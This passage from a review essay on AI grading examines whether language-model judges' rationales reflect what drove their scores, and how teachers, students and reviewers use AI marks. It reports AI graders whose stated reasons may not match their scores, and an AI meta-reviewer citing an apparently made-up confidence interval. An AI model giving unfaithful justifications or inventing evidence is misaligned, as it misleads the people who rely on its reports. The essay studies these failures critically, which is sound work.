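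LLM-FACETS comes closest to this separation. Its jury view shows each judge's score and reasoning, the spread of the scores, and a consensus score, which the user can set to the mean or the median. But it also uses a statistical test to identify "rogue judges" whose scores are far from the rest. Like Aroyo and Welty's filter for low-quality workers, this test could catch a grader with a rare but well-founded standard. An outlying score is a good reason to read the judge's rationale, but the evaluator should not discard the score for that reason alone.

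## How to check that the justifications and the disagreement are real

Two justifications shown side by side can mislead a teacher in two ways. The stated reasons may not have affected the scores, or the disagreement may occur only between runs of an AI system and not between competent teachers. These problems need separate checks, because an evaluator can pass one and fail the other.

### Does the rationale explain the score?

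A rationale is faithful if it names what actually produced the score. A rationale can be accurate about the essay and still be unfaithful. Suppose an AI grader gives a persuasive essay a 5 for ideas and gives the reason as "paragraph 4 answers the strongest objection". That may be true, but the grader might have given the essay a 5 because it is long and fluent.

A counterfactual test can tell these possibilities apart. The tester changes what the rationale cites, leaves everything else alone and sees whether the score moves:

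1. Score the original essay several times to measure the ordinary variation between runs.
2. Delete the answer to the objection and score the essay several times again.
3. Restore it, delete a passage of similar length that the rationale does not mention, and score that version too.

If the average score is 4.8 for the full text, 3.6 without the passage the rationale cites, and 4.7 without a different passage, the cited passage was worth 1.2 points and the other only 0.1, which supports the rationale. If the averages are 4.8, 4.6 and 4.6, the cited passage mattered no more than the other one.

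The score can stay the same even if the rationale is faithful, because the essay may answer the same objection in two places. A lower score can also mislead, because the deletion may have made the essay harder to follow. Replacing the passage with a weak answer of the same length reduces these problems. The test also works in reverse. If the rationale lists an unanswered objection as a fault, adding a good answer should raise the score. Moëll's experiment with weakened literary passages was a test of this kind, and it showed that DeepSeek R1 overstated the importance of vocabulary.

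### An audit of human graders

People are harder to test this way because they remember the first version of an essay. In *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) tried a substitute that needs no second marking. They used 400 sets of marks, comments and highlighted passages from ten tutors, who had assessed 100 stories by secondary-school students on ten criteria. They stored each assessment as a knowledge graph, a network that links the tutor, the story, the criteria and the passages the tutor cited. They calculated a reconstructed score from this graph, then deleted parts of the graph and calculated the score again.

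Deleting description, theme depth or characters lowered the reconstructed score by about 25% on average, while deleting the opening, ending or plot lowered it by less than 1%. Deleting the passages tutors cited had hardly any effect. Talsania and colleagues suggest that tutors may choose them mainly to justify a judgement they have already made.

That may well be true of tutors, but this calculation cannot show it. The reconstruction gives each criterion a level of support, p, based on the n passages the tutor cited for it:

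p = (1/n) × Σ (mark / maximum mark)

Every passage cited for a criterion contributes the same value to p. If a tutor gives 3 out of 4 for description and cites three passages, p is (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.75. Without one of the passages, it is (0.75 + 0.75) / 2, which is still 0.75. Removing passages doesn't change p until none are left, when it drops to 0. The tutors' actual marks stayed fixed throughout, and Talsania and colleagues accept that their results do not show what caused those marks. A real test would be to give altered essays to the same tutors months later, or to compare large groups of tutors who each see only one version.

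The audit is more informative about how tutors justify their marks. One group of tutors cited an average of 1.68 passages per essay for accuracy, while the other cited 0.68 and spread its attention more evenly across qualities such as description and theme. The tutors fell into largely the same groups when the researchers resampled the essays, which is further evidence that graders differ in stable ways. However, the researchers warn that a tutor may cite many passages for accuracy simply because spelling mistakes are easy to point to.

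### Similar scores, different reasons

A weaker check is to compare an AI grader's rationale with a human's. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, did this for 30 emails that American college students had written in Chinese. Seven language models and a certified examiner scored each email from 0 to 6 and explained the score. The researchers measured how similar the explanations were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Four of the models show the pattern:

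| Model | Agreement with examiner's scores (QWK) | Similarity of rationales, same score | Similarity of rationales, one point apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.865 | 0.452 | 0.457 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.804 | 0.574 | 0.622 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.657 | 0.597 | 0.610 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.436 | 0.446 | 0.421 |

GPT-4o's scores were closest to the examiner's, but its rationales resembled the examiner's much less than o1's did. For six of the seven models, rationales were more similar to the examiner's when the scores were one point apart than when they matched, although Hua and colleagues write that matching scores went with more similar rationales. One of these six comparisons rests on a single email. Similarity did fall when the scores were two points apart, but no model had more than four such emails.

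One examiner and 30 emails are too few to be confident in any of these differences. Similarity to a human's reasons also doesn't show that a model's justifications are faithful, because the model could reproduce the examiner's reasons perfectly and still base its scores on length.

### How much of the score is in the rationale?

If a rationale contains the real grounds for a score, a reader should be able to work out the score from the rationale alone. *Exploring the Utilities of the Rationales from Large Language Models* (Jiao, Choi and Hua, 2025) reports a version of this test on 1,800 essays from one ASAP task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored each essay and wrote a rationale. The researchers then trained seven smaller language models to predict the human score, either from the essay or from a rationale alone, and tested them on 360 essays.

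The best model trained on essays reached a QWK of 0.85, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4.1's rationales and 0.80 for GPT-5's. The rationales therefore preserved most, but not all, of the information needed to predict the human score. However, four of the seven essay-based models never identified an essay that scored 0, while every model trained on GPT-4.1's rationales identified some. Only 44 of the 1,800 essays had that score, so the smaller models had few examples to learn from, whereas GPT-4.1 could apply the rubric directly. Combining models trained on essays and on both sets of rationales gave the best result, a QWK of 0.87.

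These figures concern the human score, so they show that the rationales are informative but not that they are faithful. A test of faithfulness should use the score that the rationale's author gave as its target. The tester would also have to remove phrases such as "a solid 3", which reveal the score without explaining it.

### Are overall scores built from the parts?

An evaluator that shows trait scores and weights implies that the overall score comes from them. Bhat and Varma tested this in *What makes the whole?* with four language models that judged summaries, dialogues and essays. A combination of the trait scores explained 75.5% to 93.4% of the variance in the overall scores, which looks like strong support.

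However, trait scores can predict the overall score almost perfectly without having produced it. A judge might form an overall impression of each essay and then fill in trait scores to match, with 5s for everything in a good essay and 2s for everything in a bad one. To test for this, Bhat and Varma damaged one trait of a text at a time. They found that a judge whose overall scores fitted its trait scores well did not necessarily respond to the damage as the fit implied. The weights that Cao and colleagues fitted to judges' choices likewise predict the choices without showing what caused them.

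The judges also ranked the traits by importance very differently from people. The rank correlation between the two orderings ranged from −0.07 to 0.20, where 0 means no relation. The structure of the rubric explained 17 times as much of the variation in how judges combined traits as the choice of model did. Weights that seem to reflect a particular model's standard of good writing may therefore come largely from the rubric. Before a school describes two sets of weights as two standards, it should check that the weights stay about the same when the rubric is structured differently.

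### Judgements that never reach the score

The score can also leave out something the model has registered. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, examined the internal activity of two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, while they scored news summaries from 1 to 5. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into distinct features, and picked out a few dozen features that were linked to expert ratings. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the expert rating from those features. The table gives agreement with the experts on 320 new summaries, measured by Krippendorff's alpha:

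| Criterion | Gemma's score | Gemma's probe | Qwen's score | Qwen's probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 |
| Consistency with the source | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 |

The probe did better in seven of the eight cases, though the two gains for relevance are small enough to be chance. The comparison favours the probes because, unlike the judges, they were trained on expert ratings. When the researchers used expert ratings to adjust the reported scores too, the gap narrowed but did not close.

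The features also differed between criteria. The features found in two halves of the data overlapped more for the same criterion (0.86 for Gemma and 0.83 for Qwen) than for two different criteria (0.62 and 0.40). So these judges' scores on the four criteria did not simply reflect one general impression.

The strange results for fluency may come from the instructions. The researchers' rubric asked for text with no formatting problems, but every summary in the collection is in lower case. The experts had rated only whether sentences were well written and grammatical. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, found similar mismatches in other studies that used these summaries. One study left fluency undefined, another added its own definition, and several used different scales from the experts. Some apparent disagreement between people and AI graders therefore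 arises only because they were asked different things.

A probe shows that information is present in the model but not whether the model uses it, as Haldar and colleagues acknowledge. As a next step, they suggest altering the features to see whether the score changes, which would be a counterfactual test inside the model. Schools could not run this test on the leading commercial models, whose internal activity is not public, so changing the essay is the practical option for them.

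### Varied rationales as a sign of human disagreement

Even if every rationale is faithful, the AI graders may disagree about essays on which teachers agree, and agree about essays that divide teachers. One proposed warning sign is semantic entropy, which measures how widely a set of rationales varies in meaning. The evaluator generates several rationales for the same work and puts those with the same meaning into groups. If p is the share of rationales in each group, the entropy is:

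H = −Σ p ln p

Suppose ten rationales are grouped by meaning into groups of 6, 3 and 1. Then H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. H would be 0 if all ten had the same meaning and about 2.30 if all ten had different meanings.

Iyer, Ravikiran and colleagues (2025) tested whether this predicts disagreement between human graders in *Towards Transparent AI Grading*. Two people had already marked each of the study's 2,750 short answers by school students. GPT-4 wrote six rationales of up to 30 words for each answer. Two rationales went into the same group if each implied the other.

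Entropy was higher on average when the human marks were further apart, but it predicted the gap poorly for individual answers. Its correlation with the size of the gap was 0.17, so it accounted for about 3% of the variation. The correlation was about 0.2 in biology and English but practically zero in science and English language arts. The AUC for picking out answers with a large gap was 0.598, where 0.5 is chance.

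One of their examples helps explain the weak result. Students had to compare pandas and koalas with pythons, and both graders gave one answer the same mark. GPT-4's rationales for that mark had an entropy of 1.33, which means the six rationales fell into groups of 2, 2, 1 and 1. One rationale was that the answer made no comparison with pythons, another that it mentioned diets without contrasting them, and another that it failed to explain a similarity or difference. Iyer and colleagues take this variety as a sign of an ambiguous rubric, but the rationales look more like several descriptions of one fault, all leading to the same low mark.

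The opposite failure occurred with an answer about stretching plastics. GPT-4 gave the same reason every time, so the entropy was 0, but the human graders disagreed. Repeated runs of one model under one set of instructions can't reveal a standard that the model never applies. Two human marks are also a rough measure of whether an answer is contentious, which limits how well any signal could have done.

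Letting a model answer that it is unsure may work better. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) asked models questions about court opinions, with "hard to say" as a possible answer. The models were less certain about questions on which three human annotators agreed less. A model's uncertainty could help an evaluator decide which essays to send to a teacher, but it would not supply the competing reasons.

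### Comparing the reasoning of two agents

Tajik, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement as Data*, compared the reasoning of different AI agents instead. Their task was not grading. Two agents with different personalities, both running on the same DeepSeek model, labelled remarks from online mathematics tutoring as greetings, instructions, encouragement and so on. The researchers measured how similar the agents' written reasoning was in 9,746 pairs:

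| | Similar reasoning | Different reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same label** | 47% | 23% |
| **Different labels** | 3% | 28% |

Similarity of reasoning correlated with agreement on the label at 0.54. Some of this correlation is expected, because reasoning that ends by choosing "instruction" will contain different words from reasoning that ends by choosing "encouragement".

The 23% of pairs with the same label but different reasoning are the most relevant to grading, since comparing scores would miss them. When the researchers read a sample, they found that the agents used "guiding feedback" for at least three things: confirming an answer, correcting it and explaining a step. That is a good reason to consider splitting the category. Other differences were trivial, such as one agent working through every label in turn while the other went straight to its choice.

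The evidence for a link with human disagreement is suggestive at best. The agents' reasoning was consistently similar for greetings and encouragement, on which earlier human coders had agreed well (kappa 0.85 and 0.80), and varied more for labels on which the coders' kappa was between 0.60 and 0.66. But this is a visual comparison of a handful of labels, and it does not show that the agents disagreed about the same remarks as the people did.

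### Predicting where experts will split

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the papers' original peer reviewers and others from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, how significant it was and whether it had enough evidence.

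Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms. They agreed much more often on whether a criticism was correct (85.8% of the time) than on how significant it was (59.9%). Cohen's kappa was only about 0.3 for both, but kappa can be misleadingly low when most ratings fall into one category, as they did for correctness. The researchers therefore relied mainly on Gwet's AC1, another measure that corrects for chance, which was 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance.

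The researchers then had an AI meta-reviewer, a model that judges reviews, predict the ratings and where the two scientists would disagree. They describe 50 cases in which it predicted agreement but the scientists disagreed. In one, a reviewer had questioned how a paper calculated the power of a distant galaxy's jet. The model found that the paper used a different formula from the one the reviewer described, and confidently judged the criticism wrong. One scientist agreed, but the other thought the reviewer's broader worry about the method was sound.

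In another 30 cases, the model predicted a split but the scientists agreed. For example, it predicted that experts might differ over whether a medical test was useful when only 1.7% of its positive results were correct, but both scientists accepted the criticism. These are counts of errors, not error rates, so they show how the predictions fail but not how often. The model tended to predict agreement once it had found a relevant fact, and to predict disagreement on questions of judgement even where specialists share a standard. An evaluator with the same tendencies would hide some real disagreements and report some that don't exist.

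Letting such a model check other models' justifications would also be risky. The meta-reviewer accepted 13 criticisms that both scientists had rejected, and 10 of those came from AI reviewers. In one case, it supported its verdict by citing a confidence interval whose lower bound was above its upper bound, a detail it seems to have made up.

To measure how varied the criticisms were, Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers. The paired criticisms made the same point 21% of the time when both reviewers were AIs, compared with 3% when both were human. The number of criticisms per review may explain part of this gap. The AI reviewers could list at most five, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine, and short lists of the main problems are more likely to overlap. Still, a panel of three AI reviewers made only 46.3% of the human reviewers' specific criticisms,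 even though it found fault with most of the same parts of the papers. An area chair who saw only the AI panel's reviews would get too narrow a picture of what experts might object to.

### Testing without one correct score

The usual test of an AI grader, comparing its scores with a consensus score, makes no sense if the aim is to show why graders differ. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* separates three aims that need different tests. A system may try to cover the range of views people hold, follow one stated view faithfully, or reproduce how common each view is. An evaluator for teachers mainly needs the first two, but it also needs the third if it tells a student that "most teachers would give this a 4".

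To test the third aim, a researcher can compare whole distributions of marks. Suppose five teachers give an essay 2, 2, 3, 5 and 5, and five AI graders give it 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. Both sets average 3.4. The total variation distance adds up the differences between the shares of each mark and halves the result:

TV = ½ Σ |p − q|

Here p is the share of teachers who gave a mark and q is the share of AI graders who did. The result is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 0.8, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. The AI graders matched the average and missed the split. (This measure ignores how far apart the marks are, so a researcher may prefer one that counts a 2 against a 5 as worse than a 2 against a 3.)

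*Pluralistic Alignment* uses an example to show that even a perfect overall match can hide serious errors. In a version adapted to grading, half of a school's teachers care most about evidence and half about style. Asked whether essay 1 is better than essay 2, 80% of the evidence group and 20% of the style group say yes. An AI system that models both groups predicts the reverse, 20% and 80%. Overall, half say yes in both the real and the predicted answers, so the distance between them is 0. Within each group the distance is 0.6, and the display would attach each verdict to the wrong reasons.

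Real AI judges do not seem to recover the variation in human ratings well. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tried to predict human ratings from the scores of a whole group of judges. The scores failed to account for about 55%, about 80% or nearly 100% of the variation among the human ratings, depending on the rubric. Some of that must be human error, which no judge could predict. But on one rubric the study also compared the judges with a held-out human rater. It measured disagreement as an angle, where about 90° means the scores are unrelated. The held-out human was 74° to 78° from the other human raters, while the judges were 84° to 89° from them. The human's ratings therefore captured some of the variation that the judges missed.

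### A fair comparison with individual graders

Most schools have too few graders per essay to estimate a distribution, but they can compare an AI grader with individual people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* shows how easily such comparisons go wrong. It re-examined three studies in which language models and several people had rated code summaries, descriptions of code changes, and code readability.

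Researchers often compare a model's agreement with the pooled human label, such as the median, with the humans' agreement among themselves. This favours the model, because random errors partly cancel in a median. A fairer method holds out one human at a time and compares that person with the median of the others. Another compares both the model and the humans with single individuals. For code readability, which nine people had rated, the choice of method reversed the result:

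| Comparison | Humans (alpha) | Mistral Large (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans with each other, model with the median | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Both with a median | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Both with single individuals | 0.18 | 0.11 |

The human lead in the second row could be due to chance, because the sample was only 124 pieces of code. But the model's apparent lead in the first row came from the unequal comparison. In all nine overall comparisons across the three studies, the best models from the original papers scored below the held-out humans. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on those models.

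An evaluator that shows several justifications should be most useful on contested items, but comparing it with human raters on those items can be misleading. When all three raters gave a code summary different marks for how well it covered the code, their agreement with each other was close to 0, while GPT-4-turbo's agreement with their median was 0.41 to 0.45. The researchers picked those summaries because these same raters had disagreed, so the raters were bound to score worse than anyone who had no part in the selection. The gap is therefore not good evidence that the model can find a consensus that people miss.

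To measure this effect, the researchers put one human rater in the model's place and called a summary contested when the other two raters disagreed. On contested summaries, that rater led the other two by 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python code. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30, so it was not evidence that the model judged better than the humans. The same statistical problem would arise with student essays, although this study used software.

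For researchers who need a single figure, the study proposes Human-Ceiling Agreement, which compares a model with individual raters. Random scoring gets 0 and typical human agreement gets 1. The measure gives more weight to works on which people agree. In one comparison, the most contested half of the change descriptions received only 17% of the weight. This weighting is sensible for ranking general-purpose judges but unhelpful for an evaluator meant to explain contested cases, so its designers should report results for those cases separately.

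A school could adapt the comparison with individuals to test a whole set of standards. Several teachers would independently mark the same essays and give reasons. For each teacher, the school would use half the essays to find which displayed standard best fits the teacher's marks. It would then check on the other half whether that standard predicts the teacher's ranking and reasons better than a consensus score does. Separate halves matter because the best of four standards will fit any set of marks fairly well by luck. If no standard fits a teacher who marks consistently, the evaluator is probably missing a view. If a standard fits no teacher, the school should ask whether anyone holds it before showing it to students.

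## What teachers, students and peer reviewers do with differing assessments

Showing several justifications for a score is useful only if people judge work better, or learn more, after reading them. A direct test would randomly assign teachers to see either one justification for an essay's score or several, then compare their marks. Experiments with a single AI score measure how a suggested mark affects the person who sees it, but not what happens when two suggestions conflict.

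### A wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Teachers can overrule an AI grader only if they notice its mistakes. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether 1,339 teachers in Greece would notice them. Each teacher saw a student's five answers, a list stating which were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was always wrong. It was too harsh when four answers were correct and the work deserved 8, and too lenient when only one was correct and the work deserved 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI, and the teacher then gave their own mark.

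A teacher who simply kept the 5 would be three points away from the fair mark. The average distances were:

| | Told it was a colleague's mark | Told it was an AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh version (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient version (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

The AI label increased the distance in the harsh version by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds. In the lenient version the label made no clear difference, though that estimate was imprecise.

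Although the teachers had the correct answers, their marks were well over a point from the fair mark even when they thought a colleague had suggested the 5. Goulas and colleagues say the teachers anchored strongly on the suggestion. That is plausible, but no group marked the same work without a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference the suggestion caused.

The researchers' explanation for the effect of the AI label is less convincing. They argue that teachers let the harsh mark stand because they thought the AI was competent. But the teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own marks, and on average they rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions.

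The effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but it is uncertain whether these groups differed from other teachers. If humanities teachers are more easily swayed, that is a concern for essay marking, where there is no list of correct answers to check against. General scepticism about AI doesn't seem to be enough protection, since the teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all.

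### From one AI mark to several

A second AI opinion could help these teachers or mislead them further. If one AI suggests 5 and another suggests 8, the teacher has a reason to reread the answers. If both suggest 5, the teacher may become more confident in a wrong mark. Which happens more often depends on how often the AI graders make the same mistakes.

People may not allow for mistakes that assessments share. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information. But a doctor and an AI that examine the same unclear scan can go wrong for the same reason. A teacher who treated three similar AI graders as independent would count a shared mistake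 three times. If the graders' errors have a correlation of 0.8, their average is about as accurate as that of 1.15 independent graders, which is only slightly better than using one grader.

The Greek results also suggest that teachers should record their own mark first, then read the evidence for each AI assessment, and see the AI marks last, though this saves them much less time. Teachers ended up slightly closer to the fair mark when the AI was harsh than when it was lenient, so the results do not suggest that they would side with the harsher of two AI assessments.

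### A second reader for university essays

Universities could use AI marks to decide which essays need another look. OpRaise, the Cambridge-led project with 761 psychology essays, tested how well this might work. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* compares the official marks with the combined marks of three models, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6:

| University | Essays | Same degree class | Average gap (out of 100) |
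|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 |

University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that the models matched the degree class about half the time. That figure is correct as an average of the three universities' rates, but most of the essays came from Manchester Metropolitan, so the models matched the degree class on only about 44% of all the essays.

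The models' marks were also closer to the middle of the range. On average, they gave essays that examiners had marked at 75 several points less, and essays marked at 50 several points more. Even a perfectly accurate reader would do this to some extent, because the essays with the highest marks include some whose examiners were generous. If the official marks had a reliability of 0.6, for example, perfectly accurate marks would have only about 77% of their spread (√0.6 ≈ 0.77). The spread of the AI marks was between 47% and 82% of the human spread, depending on the model and university. Examiners' errors alone are unlikely to explain the lowest of these figures.

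OpRaise's advisory board wanted a person to set every final mark. It was open to having an AI mark in parallel, with a person reviewing large gaps between the human and AI marks. The University of Cambridge calls this role for AI a "second pair of eyes". People consulted for the project described disagreement between human and AI marks as "a signal to be understood" rather than a fault to correct.

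However, a simple rule about the size of the gap would flag the wrong essays. Suppose an AI usually halves an essay's distance from a mark of 60, and the university reviews every gap of at least 8 points:

| | Examiner's mark | AI's usual mark for such work | AI's actual mark | Gap from examiner | Gap from AI's usual mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| Essay 2 | 64 | 62 | 70 | 6 | 8 |

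The rule flags essay 1, where the AI marked excellent work as it always does, and misses essay 2, where its mark is surprising. Flagging essays by how far the AI's mark is from its usual mark would fix this. It would also account for an AI that is generous overall. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports this tendency from another study.

Disagreement among the AI models would be a less useful warning. All three gave the same degree class to 56% of the essays, and at least two agreed on more than 99%. A display of three AI marks would therefore nearly always show a majority for one class, even though the models' combined mark often put the essay in a different class from the examiner's.

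The project also ran focus groups with 25 staff and students. They tolerated differences between human markers, and some welcomed them, but they were less willing to accept differences between AI systems. The sample is small, but it suggests that students may see differences between an evaluator's AI justifications as a malfunction. They might be more receptive if each justification came with the name of a teacher willing to defend its standard.

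### Listing disagreements by size

No More Marking, a company that has teachers and AI judges choose the better of two pieces of writing, already gives schools a list of disagreements to review. Its *New feedback reports* (2025) describes a table showing how often the teachers and the AI agreed, followed by the decisions on which they disagreed. Those with the largest gap between the two pieces' scaled scores come first. In the company's example, a teacher preferred a piece with a score of 55 to one with 77. The company asks schools to report cases where they think the teacher was right, and tells them not to worry about small gaps.

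Listing the disagreements with the largest gaps first saves a lot of reading. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes an assessment in which teachers at 177 British secondary schools made 133,983 decisions. The AI disagreed with 22,913 of them, or about 129 per school. Half of these disagreements were over gaps of 15 points or less, on a scale from about 300 to 700. Only 324, fewer than two per school, were over gaps of more than 80 points.

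This order is good for finding mistakes, but it may hide differences in standards. Suppose one piece has a strong argument in clumsy prose and another has a weak argument in elegant prose. If the judges are divided about which is better, the two pieces will have similar scaled scores. A teacher who values argument may disagree with the AI, but the disagreement will appear near the bottom of the list, among those the company tells schools to ignore. To find differing standards, a school would need to look through the small gaps for teachers who repeatedly favour the same kind of writing.

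Christodoulou and Wheadon, in *The black box of AI assessment*, review the company's first year of using AI judges. They are its director of education and its chief executive. On reliability, they report that the AI judges agree with each other more than human judges do. On validity, they give several kinds of evidence:

- The AI judges agree with human choices 82–83% of the time, compared with about 85% for two humans.
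- Children's scores in one assessment predicted their scores in the next about equally well in schools that used AI judges and in schools that used human ones.
- In a set of Australian schools, scores rose quickly in the younger years and more slowly later, as earlier research on children's writing would predict.

The second and third results are encouraging, but an AI that rewarded length might produce similar patterns, because older children write more and a child who writes at length one year will probably do so the next. Christodoulou and Wheadon acknowledge that the AI has trouble with responses unlike those in its training data, which could include the most original work. Their article ends by offering a free trial of the service the company sells, so these results too need independent confirmation.

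No More Marking recommends that AI make 90% of the judgements, which still leaves a human looking at every piece twice. A user commenting on the company's site said a drawback was that staff at their school had seen very little of their pupils' writing. The school now plans to use AI for no more than half of the judgements on its younger writers. This is one school's experience, but teachers who have read little of their pupils' work will find it harder to choose between two justifications of a mark.

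### How students respond to ratings and feedback

Students who use AI feedback already encounter differing ratings, though the ratings don't always differ for good reasons. In *Generative AI Feedback, English Writing and Teacher Rubrics*, Zheldibayeva, Nascimento and colleagues (2026) followed 143 students at five American schools who used CyberScholar, a tool that applies a teacher's own rubric to a draft, gives it stars for each criterion and explains the ratings. Most of the students who answered the survey or joined a focus group wanted to use CyberScholar again.

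At one school, however, some students submitted the same text twice and got different ratings. One wrote, "It made me unsure of what score my paper should have actually gotten". The rubric and the text had not changed, so the difference was random variation rather than a second standard, but the student could not have known this. An evaluator that shows a student two ratings should first average out random variation, then explain the standard behind each rating.

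Agreement can also influence students. One boy did not believe his teacher's comment that his transitions between ideas were abrupt. When CyberScholar made the same criticism, he decided it must be right and revised his work. The criticism may well have been fair, but the tool used his teacher's rubric, so it was not a fully independent second opinion.

The teachers disagreed about the stars. One found they encouraged students to revise and didn't feel like a grade. Another thought they distracted students from the comments, and worried that a strong student with three stars out of four might not read the comments at all. Zheldibayeva and colleagues recommend making scores less prominent than explanations. They were surprised by how readily students rejected or questioned the AI's suggestions when teachers presented them as advice. This is a hopeful sign for showing several justifications,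 which students would need to weigh critically. But the study relied on surveys, interviews and observation over one semester, and did not measure whether the students' writing improved.

Earlier experience suggests that students will need help interpreting the feedback. *Expertise as Elaboration* (Young, 2023) describes Project Topeka, which gave American students aged about 11 to 14 automated scores and comments on argumentative essays between 2020 and 2022. Almost all the teachers surveyed agreed with the scores, but most also said that students were confused about how to respond to the feedback, so teachers had to interpret it for them.

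The software also seemed to apply the rubric differently from the teachers. Under "Claim and Focus", it appeared to look for particular sentences that stated a claim, while teachers considered whether the whole essay supported the claim. A student who added the missing sentence might therefore satisfy the software but not the teacher. If students struggle to act on one set of comments, two conflicting sets will probably require even more of the teacher's time. Digital Promise, the non-profit organisation that surveyed the teachers, sponsored Young's article.

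### Reviewers who check each other's critiques

Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, where they gave an area chair several differing judgements of one paper. Tools such as ReviewMap organise reviews that people have already written, whereas Wang and colleagues had people and an AI examine each other's critiques. Their principle was that whoever writes a critique should not decide alone how much it counts.

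They used a paper that ICLR had rejected in 2025 after its four reviewers disagreed. In one part of the trial, ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a critique without a score, and four newly recruited researchers read the critique and rated the paper. In the other part, ChatGPT read the original reviews without their scores, inferred the score that best fitted each one, and flagged possible weaknesses in the reviews. The scores, out of 10, were:

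| Who gave the scores | Scores |
|---|---|
| Original reviewers | 3, 6, 6, 8 |
| New researchers, after reading the AI's critique | 5, 5, 5, 6 |
| ChatGPT, inferring scores from the original reviews | 6, 8, 6, 8 |

The new researchers' scores were much closer together than the original ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared critique may have anchored the new researchers. The two groups also consisted of different people, and two of the new researchers never consulted the paper. If anchoring was the cause, showing panel members the same rationale before they form their own views could remove the disagreement the panel is meant to reveal.

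One reviewer gave the paper a 3, but ChatGPT inferred a 6 from the text of the review. The reviewer's written reasons may not have justified such a low score, or the reviewer may have given the faults more weight than ChatGPT did. ChatGPT may also score generously. When Wang and colleagues had it rate the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8, while the four people who read that critique gave 5s and a 6. The gap between the 3 and the 6 gives an area chair good reason to ask the reviewer for an explanation, but not to change the score.

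The area chair received the results of both parts and recommended rejection, as the conference had. Asked afterwards, the chair said the procedure made no difference to the difficulty of the task or the quality of the recommendation. This result bears most directly on whether several assessments help the person who decides, but it is one person's opinion about one paper.

The effect on the total workload is also unclear. If a full review takes time F and checking someone else's critique takes time S, the proposed system replaces four full reviews with two reviews and two human checks:

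4F → 2F + 2S

If a check (S) takes a third as long as a review (F), the reviewers' total time falls from 4F to about 2.7F. All four new researchers found checking easier than ordinary reviewing, which suggests that S is smaller than F, but for two of them part of the saving may have come from not reading the paper. The formula also leaves out the area chair's time. Three of the researchers thought the procedure improved their work, and one thought it made it worse.

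### Reading time, false balance and choosing a favourite

Several full-length AI assessments would take a long time to read. OpRaise found that human feedback averaged between 100 and 200 words per essay, and that AI feedback was three to eight times longer. If a typical human comment has 150 words, three AI assessments would total 1,350 to 3,600 words. A teacher reading 240 words a minute would need about 6 to 15 minutes per essay, or roughly 3 to 7.5 hours for a class of 30, plus the time to read the essays. Limiting each assessment to 150 words would cut the total for the class to about an hour. When OpRaise limited AI feedback to the length of the human comments, its focus groups found it hard to tell the two apart.

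A display with two equal columns can also create false balance, the impression that two views have equal support when they don't. In No More Marking's review of its largest disagreements, Christodoulou and Wheadon attribute most of them to teachers who pressed the wrong button or were misled by bad handwriting. A language model could easily write a plausible justification for an accidental choice, and readers would then mistake the accident for a real opinion. The evaluator should therefore prompt teachers to confirm surprising choices before it generates justifications for them. It could also show how many teachers at the school hold each standard. A standard that only one teacher in ten holds may still be right, but students should know how unusual it is before they rewrite an essay to meet it.

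People may also choose whichever justification supports what they already think. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers may favour recommendations that match their first impressions, although their experiment did not test this. With several justifications available, a teacher could nearly always find one that matches. Suppose two students write equally good essays, each worth 4.4 under a standard that favours ideas and 3.6 under one that favours form. A teacher who applied the first standard to a favourite student and the second to the other could plausibly defend both marks. This would bring back the unfairness of marks that depend on which grader a student gets, even though both students had the same teacher.

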